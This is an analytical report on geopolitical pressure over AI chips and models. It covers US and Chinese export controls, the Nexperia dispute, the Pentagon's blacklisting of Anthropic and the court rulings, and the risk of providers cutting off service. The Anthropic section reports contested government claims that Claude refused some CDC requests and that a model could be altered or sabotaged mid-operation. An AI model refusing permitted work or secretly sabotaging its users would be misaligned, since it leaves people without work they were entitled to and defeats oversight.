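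TSMC's pledged investment in the United States rose from $165 billion before the January agreement to $365 billion by December 2026. It added $100 billion in July, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) presented as a result of the agreement. *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company pledged another $100 billion on 4 December at a ceremony that Trump attended.

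The tariffs do not explain all of this investment. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020, demand for AI chips has risen sharply since, and its largest customers are American. The company says it bases its investments on market conditions and what customers need. Taiwan's deputy premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said that the $250 billion reflected companies' existing plans and that her government did not intend to move the industry abroad. The threat probably made the American projects larger and brought them forward, but the pledges alone don't show by how much, and companies may not build everything they have pledged.

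Washington argues that it cannot safely depend on chips from an island that China claims. But many Taiwanese see this dependence as protection, because it gives the United States a reason to defend them. Beijing called the deal "an economic plunder". A 100% tariff would also be expensive for American companies, which would pay it on the chips they buy for their data centres. The January duty exempts several uses, which suggests that officials know this.

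### Micron, Nvidia and access to the Chinese market

China can hurt foreign chipmakers by closing its market to them. In May 2023 its internet regulator said memory chips from the American company Micron had failed a security review, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. The regulator cited serious security risks but published no technical evidence. It had begun the review less than six months after the American export controls on chips of October 2022, so many observers saw the ban as retaliation.

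Beijing did not say what Washington could do to have the ban on Micron lifted, and Washington tightened its chip controls again in October 2023. Micron lost business in Chinese data centres, but the ban did China fairly little harm because buyers could turn to Samsung, SK Hynix or Chinese suppliers.

In December 2024, days after the United States restricted exports to 140 more Chinese companies and sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, China's market regulator opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli networking firm. China had approved the purchase in 2020 with conditions. One required Nvidia to give rivals information about new Mellanox products within 90 days, according to Engadget's *Chinese regulators are investigating NVIDIA for potential antitrust violations*.

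In September 2025, during US-China trade talks in Madrid, China's regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the anti-monopoly law. It did not specify which condition Nvidia had violated or announce a penalty. The law allows fines of 1% to 10% of the previous year's revenue (The Tech Portal, *China’s regulator finds Nvidia violated anti-monopoly law after preliminary probe*, 2025), which gave Beijing something to offer in negotiations. The White House's summary of that autumn's truce between Trump and Xi Jinping lists a Chinese promise to end investigations of American chip companies.

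China's restrictions on buying Nvidia's chips have done more damage. In August 2025 Chinese authorities reportedly told companies to avoid the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules, especially for work linked to government or national security. In May 2026, while Nvidia's chief executive was visiting China with Trump, customs officials blocked a gaming chip that AI developers had been buying as a substitute. Antena 3's *Beijingul a interzis un cip Nvidia*, citing the *Financial Times*, adds that Beijing was blocking the more powerful H200, although Washington had approved its sale to Alibaba and Tencent.

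Nvidia still made some sales in China despite the blockade. In November it reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue there from the H200 and related chips, but said it had since stopped shipping the H200 to China, according to Business Today's *Nvidia faces California probe over restricted China chip flows and investor disclosures*.

Beijing argues that Nvidia's chips might contain hidden functions that could track them or shut them down. Nvidia denies this, but some members of Congress had proposed requiring location tracking in exported chips, so the worry had some basis. Trump attributed the restrictions to China's wish to develop its own chips. Either motive could lead to the same ban, and neither requires a concession from Washington. The purchasing restrictions are therefore mostly industrial policy and an effort to keep out chips seen as a security risk, rather than coercion. They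 leave Chinese AI developers with weaker chips, while Huawei expected its AI chip sales to rise by at least 60% in 2026.

### Rare earths and other materials

China has more leverage over materials, because foreign buyers have few alternatives. It supplied 99% of the world's gallium in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*. Gallium is used in power electronics and radio equipment, while AI processors are made of silicon. Rare-earth magnets are used in motors, including those in chipmaking machines. In December 2024 Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, in response to Trump's worldwide tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them.

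On 9 October 2025 China extended its rare-earth export controls to foreign companies. Under the new rules, a company anywhere in the world would have needed Chinese permission to export a product containing more than 0.1% Chinese rare-earth material, or one made with Chinese extraction or processing technology, as Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* explains. A European toolmaker sending a machine with Chinese magnets to Taiwan might have had to apply to Beijing, with all its documents in Chinese. The rules worked much like the American foreign direct product rule. Beijing would have decided case by case on materials for advanced chips and for AI research with possible military uses.

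Trump replied by threatening a 100% tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*. At the end of October he and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea. China suspended the October rules for a year and separately suspended the ban on gallium and the other materials until 27 November 2026. The United States cut its average tariff on Chinese goods from 57% to 47%. It also agreed to delay its Affiliates Rule, which would have extended American export restrictions to companies at least half owned by a firm on the US blacklist, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025).

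China used its controls on materials to win relief from an American export control, though it did not gain access to Nvidia's best chips. Washington's threats also worked, since China's October rules never took full effect. Both governments had described their controls as security measures, then suspended them as part of a trade bargain, which makes both security arguments less convincing.

When the suspensions were due to end, Beijing extended them by only two months. Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports that on 9 November 2026 it extended the pause in the October rules to 10 January 2027. The wider trade truce expires the same day. On 24 November Beijing extended the suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) quotes the analyst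 Bonnie Glaser, who notes that ordinary licensing and a ban on sales to American military users remain in place. On 25 November Washington proposed a 20% tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity, and Beijing said it reserved the right to respond.

Short extensions do China little harm and let it maintain its threat during the negotiations. The controls themselves do it more harm. Chinese rare-earth exports fell for three consecutive months before rebounding by 75% in October 2025, and Western governments are paying for new mines and refineries that would compete with China's. In November 2025 Tom's Hardware expected none of those projects to reach significant scale within a year, so the threat should remain useful for some time.

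Beijing used the same kind of control against Europe on 24 July 2026, when it banned exports of *dual-use* items (those with civilian and military uses) to 14 European organisations. The ban also covers foreign companies that pass on such goods from China. The targets included the German arms maker Rheinmetall and III-V Lab, a French semiconductor research laboratory, according to Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026). The dispute was over EU sanctions rather than AI or chip rules. A day earlier, the EU had sanctioned 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong over Russia's war in Ukraine, as Associated Press' *China slaps export controls on 14 EU entities in retaliation* (2026) reports.

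China's commerce ministry cited national security and non-proliferation, but its spokesperson also called the measure a response to the EU's sanctions, and the matching number supports that explanation. China's mission to the EU demanded that Brussels "immediately correct its wrongdoing", according to Anadolu's *China protests EU sanctions on Chinese firms over Russia* (2026). The mission gave no deadline. Chinese exporters lose only 14 customers under the ban, but the EU would have to weaken its Russia policy to meet the demand. That would be a large concession to spare 14 organisations, some of which may find other suppliers.

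### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips for cars and household electronics. It has almost nothing to do with AI, but its case shows what can happen when governments try to control different parts of the same chip company.

At the end of September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a chipmaker owned by Wingtech, saying it feared Nexperia would move technology and production to China. An Amsterdam court then suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, and put Wingtech's voting rights under independent administration. The Dutch had also come under American pressure. Wingtech was on the US blacklist, and the Affiliates Rule would have extended the restrictions to Nexperia. Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch months earlier that Zhang would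 almost certainly have to be replaced for Nexperia to get an exemption.

On 4 October China stopped exports of Nexperia's finished chips. The company made most of its wafers in Europe but sent them abroad for packaging, and about 70% of its shipments came from one plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Carmakers soon faced shortages, and Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico. The missing parts were cheap, but carmakers have to test and approve replacements before using them.

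China wanted the Dutch to reverse their intervention. It eased the export stop in early November, after the Busan truce, and the Dutch minister suspended his order later that month as a concession to Beijing. He had no power to make the judges return Nexperia to Wingtech, and the court's measures stayed in force, as Jacobs notes in *Nexperia and Wingtech feud escalates, raising new fears of global chip disruptions*.

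Meanwhile Nexperia's Chinese arm declared itself independent, and the Dutch headquarters stopped sending it wafers, saying the Chinese arm had not paid. In February 2026 the court ordered a formal investigation of Nexperia's management. By March the Chinese arm was producing chips from wafers obtained elsewhere, and in May Wingtech sued Nexperia and three of its managers in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan, about €1 billion. Evertiq's *Wingtech sues Nexperia leadership* (2026) explains that the suit relies on China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and alleges that the Dutch measures discriminated against a Chinese company.

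Nexperia has since sought $2 billion in damages in Amsterdam, accusing Wingtech and others of building a rival supply chain. Wingtech rejects the claim, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). In mid-November the Amsterdam court placed new restrictions on Wingtech's dealings with Nexperia. By then, Wingtech's shares had lost more than 70% of their value that year, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

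The export stop was an effective threat because it hurt carmakers in several countries within weeks. But it also gave Nexperia's Dutch managers a strong reason to move production out of China. They planned a $300 million expansion in Malaysia and wanted to source 90% of production outside China by mid-2026. The Dutch government kept Wingtech from controlling Nexperia's European business, but this led to job losses, disrupted deliveries and a new competitor in China formed from half of the company.

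## How governments press their own AI and chip companies

A government usually has more power over domestic companies than over foreign ones. It may be a domestic company's largest customer, it issues the company's licences, and it can investigate the managers. The company's main protection is that courts can hold the government to the law, if they are independent enough to do so.

### The levers

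Procurement is the mildest form of pressure. A ministry that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, which is ordinary bargaining as long as the supplier loses only that ministry's business. Blacklisting goes further because it makes other customers stop buying too. A state can also refuse a licence that the company needs, or use emergency powers. The US Defense Production Act of 1950, for example, lets the president make companies put government orders ahead of all others.

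An investigation can hurt a company even when the complaint against it is sound. In April 2021 China's market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its dominance in online shopping, a case unrelated to AI. The regulator had opened the case two months after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech, so other founders could infer that the speech had prompted it.

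The United States has also taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past investments in China. The two men met four days later, and on 22 August Intel agreed to give the government about 10% of the company for $8.9 billion. Most of that money came from grants that the government had awarded to Intel but not yet paid. Intel got cash that it badly needed, but Trump's own account describes a concession made under threat. He said afterwards that Tan had come in wanting to keep his job and had ended up giving the country $10 billion.

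### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The company's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. At first, the Pentagon did not treat these terms as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. This history comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

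In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI can do. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because together they implied that Anthropic was both essential and a danger to national security.

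Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

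The last of these measures, a boycott, threatened Anthropic far more than the loss of a $200 million contract. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the consequences of dealing with it. One partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. The government later conceded that no statute authorised the boycott.

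Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March under two procurement laws. His chief negotiator, Emil Michael, had written the memorandum calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts, one for each law.

### The case for military control

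The government mainly argues that the armed forces can't depend on a supplier that might overrule them. Officers need to know that a tool will work when they use it, and they can't easily check an AI model for hidden restrictions. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) quotes a government lawyer's worry that Anthropic would not only object but "manipulate the software". At a hearing in May, another government lawyer told the judges that the company was in effect demanding "an operational veto", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

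Michael gave three examples. Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a ban. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Claude had refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

Another argument, based on democracy, is that elected leaders and the law, not a company's terms of service, should decide how the military uses a weapon. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

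These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but they don't explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a defence contractor could not use it for unrelated civilian work. Some of the examples also look weaker in context. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Before the Pentagon acted, Amodei had told it that Anthropic did not object to the military operation.

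### The California ruling on retaliation

Lin blocked all the measures on 26 March while the case continued. On 27 August she granted summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial because the parties did not dispute the key facts.

To prove unlawful retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the penalties would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the penalties. The government then had to show that it would have imposed the penalties even without that motive.

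Much of the evidence came from the officials' own words. In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance". Michael wrote in a four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, that the risk had grown because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The penalties came a day after Amodei's public refusal, and Hegseth announced them before his department had written its justification.

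The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without going public. Lin rejected this because Anthropic had kept the restrictions for two years, and nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. She also noted that the government had argued in a filing that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever its contract said. She concluded from this that accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February would not have spared Anthropic the penalties.

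If she is right, the ultimatum lacked the assurance that coercion needs, which is that complying will avert the punishment. But Michael's emails suggest otherwise, and Lin herself thought it plausible that officials would have quietly made a deal after punishing the company in public. The government's lawyers may have adopted the broader theory only to defend a decision that Hegseth had already made.

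The government's technical argument also changed during the lawsuit. Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version first. The government did not rebut this evidence, but then argued that a future version might already be sabotaged when it arrived.

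Lin found several other violations. Anthropic had received no notice or chance to respond before the penalties. Hegseth had not explained, as the law required, why milder measures would fail. Pentagon rules also called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it while negotiating with the company. But Lin ruled against Anthropic's argument that Trump had violated the separation of powers, and she left the Pentagon free to buy from other suppliers.

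### The Washington ruling on the second law

The other case went to a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They wrote in their *Order* (2026) that it raised "novel and difficult questions" and that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But they gave more weight to the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict". They also noted evidence that Anthropic's refusal had won it customers.

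On 25 September the same judges upheld the designation by two votes to one. The result differed from Lin's mainly because the second law defines a supply-chain risk more broadly.

| | First law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Second law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest conduct covered | To "otherwise subvert" a system | To "otherwise manipulate" a product |
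| Court | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
| Early ruling | Blocked the measures on 26 March | Left the designation in force on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September |

The majority held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that the company might have noble intentions and said it had "no quarrel" with the California decision, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It also rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, having called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing.

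The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could change the military version of Claude after installation. The majority relied instead on the company's control over training and updates, and on tasks that Claude had refused, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

This reading could cover almost any AI supplier, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The defence secretary must still find that excluding a supplier is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available, but judges who defer to him on national security may not check those findings closely. Anthropic argues that the majority extended a law aimed at hostile foreigners to "every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. CCIA, a trade group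 that had supported Anthropic in court, also warns of uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work. The ruling does not bar other agencies from using Claude, or contractors from using it for other customers. Lin's judgment was still in force when the appeals court ruled, although Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* had reported that the government would probably appeal.

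On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full appeals court. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

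### Selling export licences to Nvidia

In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip in China. That August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China in return for licences. Trump said he had asked for 20% and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down. AMD agreed to the same share for its own chip for the Chinese market.

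The arrangement faced two legal objections. The Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state, and in 1998 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a harbour tax on exports under that clause. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also forbids charging a fee for an export licence application. The government could answer that the companies had agreed to pay, and that chips made in Taiwan are not exports from an American state.

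Another objection, on policy grounds, is that a payment to the US Treasury doesn't make a chip safer if it would help the Chinese military, and if it wouldn't, the security reason for restricting it is weak.

In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% share. This time the government collected its share through a tariff. The chips go from Taiwan to the United States for independent testing, incur the 25% chip duty introduced in January 2026, and then continue to China. An import duty is easier to defend than a payment for a licence, but its exemptions cover most chips that stay in the country, so critics can call it a disguised export tax.

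The first arrangement raised little, if anything. In August 2025, Nvidia told investors that Washington had not published a rule to put the 15% share into effect. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20 chips in the following quarter, and 15% of that would have been $7.5 million. A 25% duty on the $2.4 billion in Chinese sales that Nvidia reported in November 2026 would be up to $600 million. This is an estimate rather than a published receipt, and it is an upper limit because the duty depends on the chips' value at customs.

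### Chinese instructions on which chips to buy

The US government charges Nvidia for permission to sell chips in China, and the Chinese government also tells companies there whether they may buy them. The *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 in August 2025 and the next month told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D.

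In November 2025 Reuters reported that the instructions had spread to new state-funded data centres, which had to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Reuters also reported that chipmakers adding capacity had to buy at least half of their new equipment from Chinese suppliers, although officials made exceptions where no Chinese machine was good enough.

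Beijing has published few of these instructions, and most accounts come from unnamed people at the companies. Officials can easily relax an unpublished instruction when domestic chips run short, and companies have little to challenge in court. Chinese companies also need government approval for data centres, share listings and new AI services, so officials rarely have to name a penalty. Some local governments also cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips.

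The policy has also slowed companies down. According to the *Financial Times*, officials encouraged DeepSeek to train a new model on Huawei's chips, but technical failures forced it to return to Nvidia's for training and delayed the release. Supporters can argue that Huawei will improve only if it has demanding customers, and that a company relying on Nvidia could lose its supply whenever the US government changes its position. Chinese companies have rarely objected in public. Some have instead trained models in South-East Asian data centres, where they can still use Nvidia's chips.

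### When a company can refuse

Anthropic could refuse because the Pentagon contract was small compared with its other business. The boycott would have been harder to withstand, but Lin blocked it within a month. Nvidia was in a weaker position because only Washington could license its sales to China. Giving up 15% of the revenue from those sales was better than having none, and even if Nvidia had won a lawsuit over the fee, officials could still have refused the licences.

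A government agency that wants a company's next product also has a reason to limit the company's punishment. In April 2026, while the government was defending its blacklisting of Anthropic in court, White House officials discussed possible uses of the company's new model, Mythos, with Amodei. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. Competitors weaken the protection that this demand gives a company, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion.

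American law protects a company's criticism of the government better than its refusal to accept the government's contract terms. Anthropic won in California partly because officials had punished it for arguing in public. A company that quietly rejected the same terms would have a weaker free-speech claim, and under the Washington ruling the Pentagon could still exclude it because of the restrictions it trains into its model.

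## Withholding chips, cloud services and models from other countries

A government whose companies make the best AI chips and models can set conditions before it lets them supply another country, or it can cut off foreign customers who already depend on them. A cutoff disrupts those customers immediately, while a buyer that rejects the conditions loses nothing it already had and can look for another seller.

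Conditions on a first sale are therefore usually closer to ordinary bargaining, but they can lead to the second kind of pressure. A country that fills a data centre with American processors will later want replacements, software updates and the next generation of chips, and it may need new licences to get them.

### Chips for the United Arab Emirates

G42 is an AI and cloud company in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The company used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese technology firms, so American officials feared that advanced chips sold to it could help China. In October 2023 the United States announced that it would require a licence for sales of the best AI chips to the UAE.

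In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that the company could not work with both the United States and China and was phasing out Chinese hardware. G42's investment fund then sold its Chinese shares. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board, and the two companies gave the US and UAE governments assurances about security.

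A much larger offer followed in May 2025, when Trump visited Abu Dhabi and the two governments announced an AI campus that could eventually draw five gigawatts of power. Reuters reported preliminary terms that would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with 100,000 for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. In return, the UAE promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as those it built at home, and to bring its security rules closer to American ones.

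The Commerce Department has granted licences slowly and for fewer chips than the preliminary terms allowed. In November 2025 it let G42 buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors, about a third of the company's yearly share under those terms, and attached security and reporting requirements. The UAE is still subject to licensing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a November 2026 rule restored earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries, one of which includes the UAE.

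G42 could comply because the main demand was clear and within its power. Removing Chinese equipment also dealt directly with the risk that worried Washington, whereas investing in American data centres does not stop a chip in Abu Dhabi from reaching China. The timing favoured the United States, because G42 began giving up its Chinese suppliers almost two years before it received this licence and by then had few alternatives left to bargain with.

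### Malaysia and the warning about Huawei's chips

On 13 May 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced that using Huawei's Ascend AI processors anywhere in the world violated American export controls. It soon dropped that wording, but its guidance still warned that Huawei had probably made three Ascend models with American technology and without the necessary licence, so foreign users could also face penalties.

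China's commerce ministry replied on 21 May that anyone who carried out the American measure, or helped to, might break Chinese law. A data-centre company in a third country could therefore risk an American penalty for installing Ascend chips and a Chinese one for refusing them on Washington's instructions.

Malaysia faced this problem between the two statements. On 19 May its deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced a national AI system that would run on Huawei hardware, with 3,000 Ascend units due by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei the next day without explanation. The trade ministry later described the project as a private venture that the government had not endorsed, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia.

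There is no public record of an American demand in the hours before the withdrawal, and the minister may have announced more than her government had agreed to. But Malaysia also had good reasons to avoid a quarrel with the United States, because it was negotiating over tariffs and its fast-growing data-centre industry relied on American chips. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to re-export those chips, which addressed US concerns about smuggling to China.

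### Licences for rented chips

Despite Malaysia's permit system, BIS published a rule in November 2026 that requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The stated reason, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, is that these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Days earlier, Malaysia's trade minister had said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

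The rule also closes a gap that Chinese companies had used by renting Nvidia processors in South-East Asia instead of importing them. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other restricted countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the limit applies across linked sites and includes computing that an intermediary uses to train models for a restricted company.

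The limit is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives 1,979 × 8, or 15,832 units, so the limit equals about 758 H100s. Developers train leading models on many thousands of chips, so a Chinese company can still rent enough for modest work but not for a frontier model.

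If a data centre refuses to give information about its customers, the supplier must assume the forbidden use is taking place. Operators that already serve restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence. According to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), BIS will judge applications case by case, and the rule formally ends the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which had sorted countries into tiers but never came into use.

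The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from evading existing controls. Most of the rule is meant to deny China access. But The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or blacklisting. That part is coercive because it threatens governments with a penalty if they don't police their own data centres.

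Companies headquartered in the United States do not need the new licences for the five countries, but they have to file reports. A Malaysian cloud firm therefore has to wait for permission to buy chips that Amazon can send to its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence. The exemption gives the five countries a reason to host American clouds instead of building up their own, although American officials can argue that American firms are easier to supervise.

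### Full packages and a paused partnership

Trump signed an order in July 2025 to promote exports of complete American AI systems, and the Commerce Department launched the export programme that October. Groups of companies offer a foreign buyer chips, servers, cloud services, models, security and applications as one package, and US agencies can help with loans and guarantees. In February 2026 American officials promoted the programme at an AI summit in New Delhi and said that companies from partner countries could take part.

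Buying chips, cloud services and models as a package spares a country with few engineers from having to make parts from different suppliers work together, and cheap credit may determine whether it can build anything at all. But a buyer that gets all three from one country can later lose them all in the same dispute, and replacing one part may mean replacing the rest.

The United States and Britain signed a technology agreement in September 2025, during Trump's state visit, and promised to cooperate on AI, quantum computing and nuclear power. American companies announced about £31 billion of investment alongside it. The text included a condition unrelated to security, that the agreement would take effect as the two governments made substantive progress on their wider trade deal.

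In December 2025 Washington paused the agreement. Press reports attributed the decision to American frustration over Britain's 2% digital services tax, food standards and online safety rules, none of which is an AI rule. Britain also stood to lose little, because the agreement covered cooperation between governments, not the companies' investments. Microsoft could still build data centres in Britain, and British firms could still buy Nvidia chips.

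| Country | What the United States offered | What it wanted | State of the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, under preliminary terms | Removal of Chinese equipment, security rules, investment in America | Licence for up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents for G42 in November 2025 |
| Malaysia | Continued access to American chips | Controls on resale and on renting to Chinese firms | New licence requirement since November 2026 |
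| Britain | Cooperation on AI, quantum computing and nuclear power | Progress on trade, including digital and food rules | Paused in December 2025 |
| Any approved buyer | Complete AI packages, with help on finance | Use of American systems instead of Chinese ones | Programme launched in October 2025 |

### China's competing offers

Countries can resist American conditions more easily if China offers a usable alternative. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had offered a few thousand older Ascend 910B chips to possible customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. Huawei had also offered remote use of a more powerful system in China, but had not completed any deals. The number of chips on offer was very small compared with the 500,000 Nvidia chips a year in the UAE's preliminary terms.

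Huawei also had few chips to export. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that he expected the company to make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year, nearly all of them for customers in China. Kessler had an interest in playing down Chinese competition. But Beijing has also ordered Chinese data centres to use domestic chips, which leaves Huawei fewer to export.

China is a stronger competitor in models, because Alibaba, DeepSeek and others let anyone download many of theirs. A country still needs chips to run them, so a free Chinese model may run on licensed American chips.

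### What a provider can switch off

The harm from a cut-off depends on where the customer's systems run. A provider can disable an account on its own servers within minutes, but it usually can't shut down a chip it has already sold to a customer abroad.

| What the customer uses | What the provider can do | When the customer feels it | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted AI model | Disable the model or the customer's access key | At the next request | Other models, including downloaded ones |
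| Cloud account | Suspend it and stop its servers | Within minutes | Copies of data and systems held elsewhere |
| Email and office accounts | Block users from signing in | Within minutes | Files saved on the customer's own machines |
| Installed software | Refuse to renew the licence | Days to months | The program, until its licence runs out |
| Updates | Stop sending them | Weeks to years | The old version, with more and more security holes |
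| Chips already delivered | Withhold repairs and technical support | Months to years | The chips themselves |

Customers may not know how much they depend on a given model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that companies reach models through sales platforms, coding tools and autonomous agents as well as by logging in directly. Some of these tools switch to the newest model automatically, so a firm can come to rely on it without anyone deciding to. Switching to another model may take an engineer an hour, but a bank or hospital may have to test the replacement before using it.

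### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

The Indian company Nayara Energy runs one of the country's largest oil refineries and is 49% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara to reduce Russia's oil income. Four days later Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and Teams accounts.

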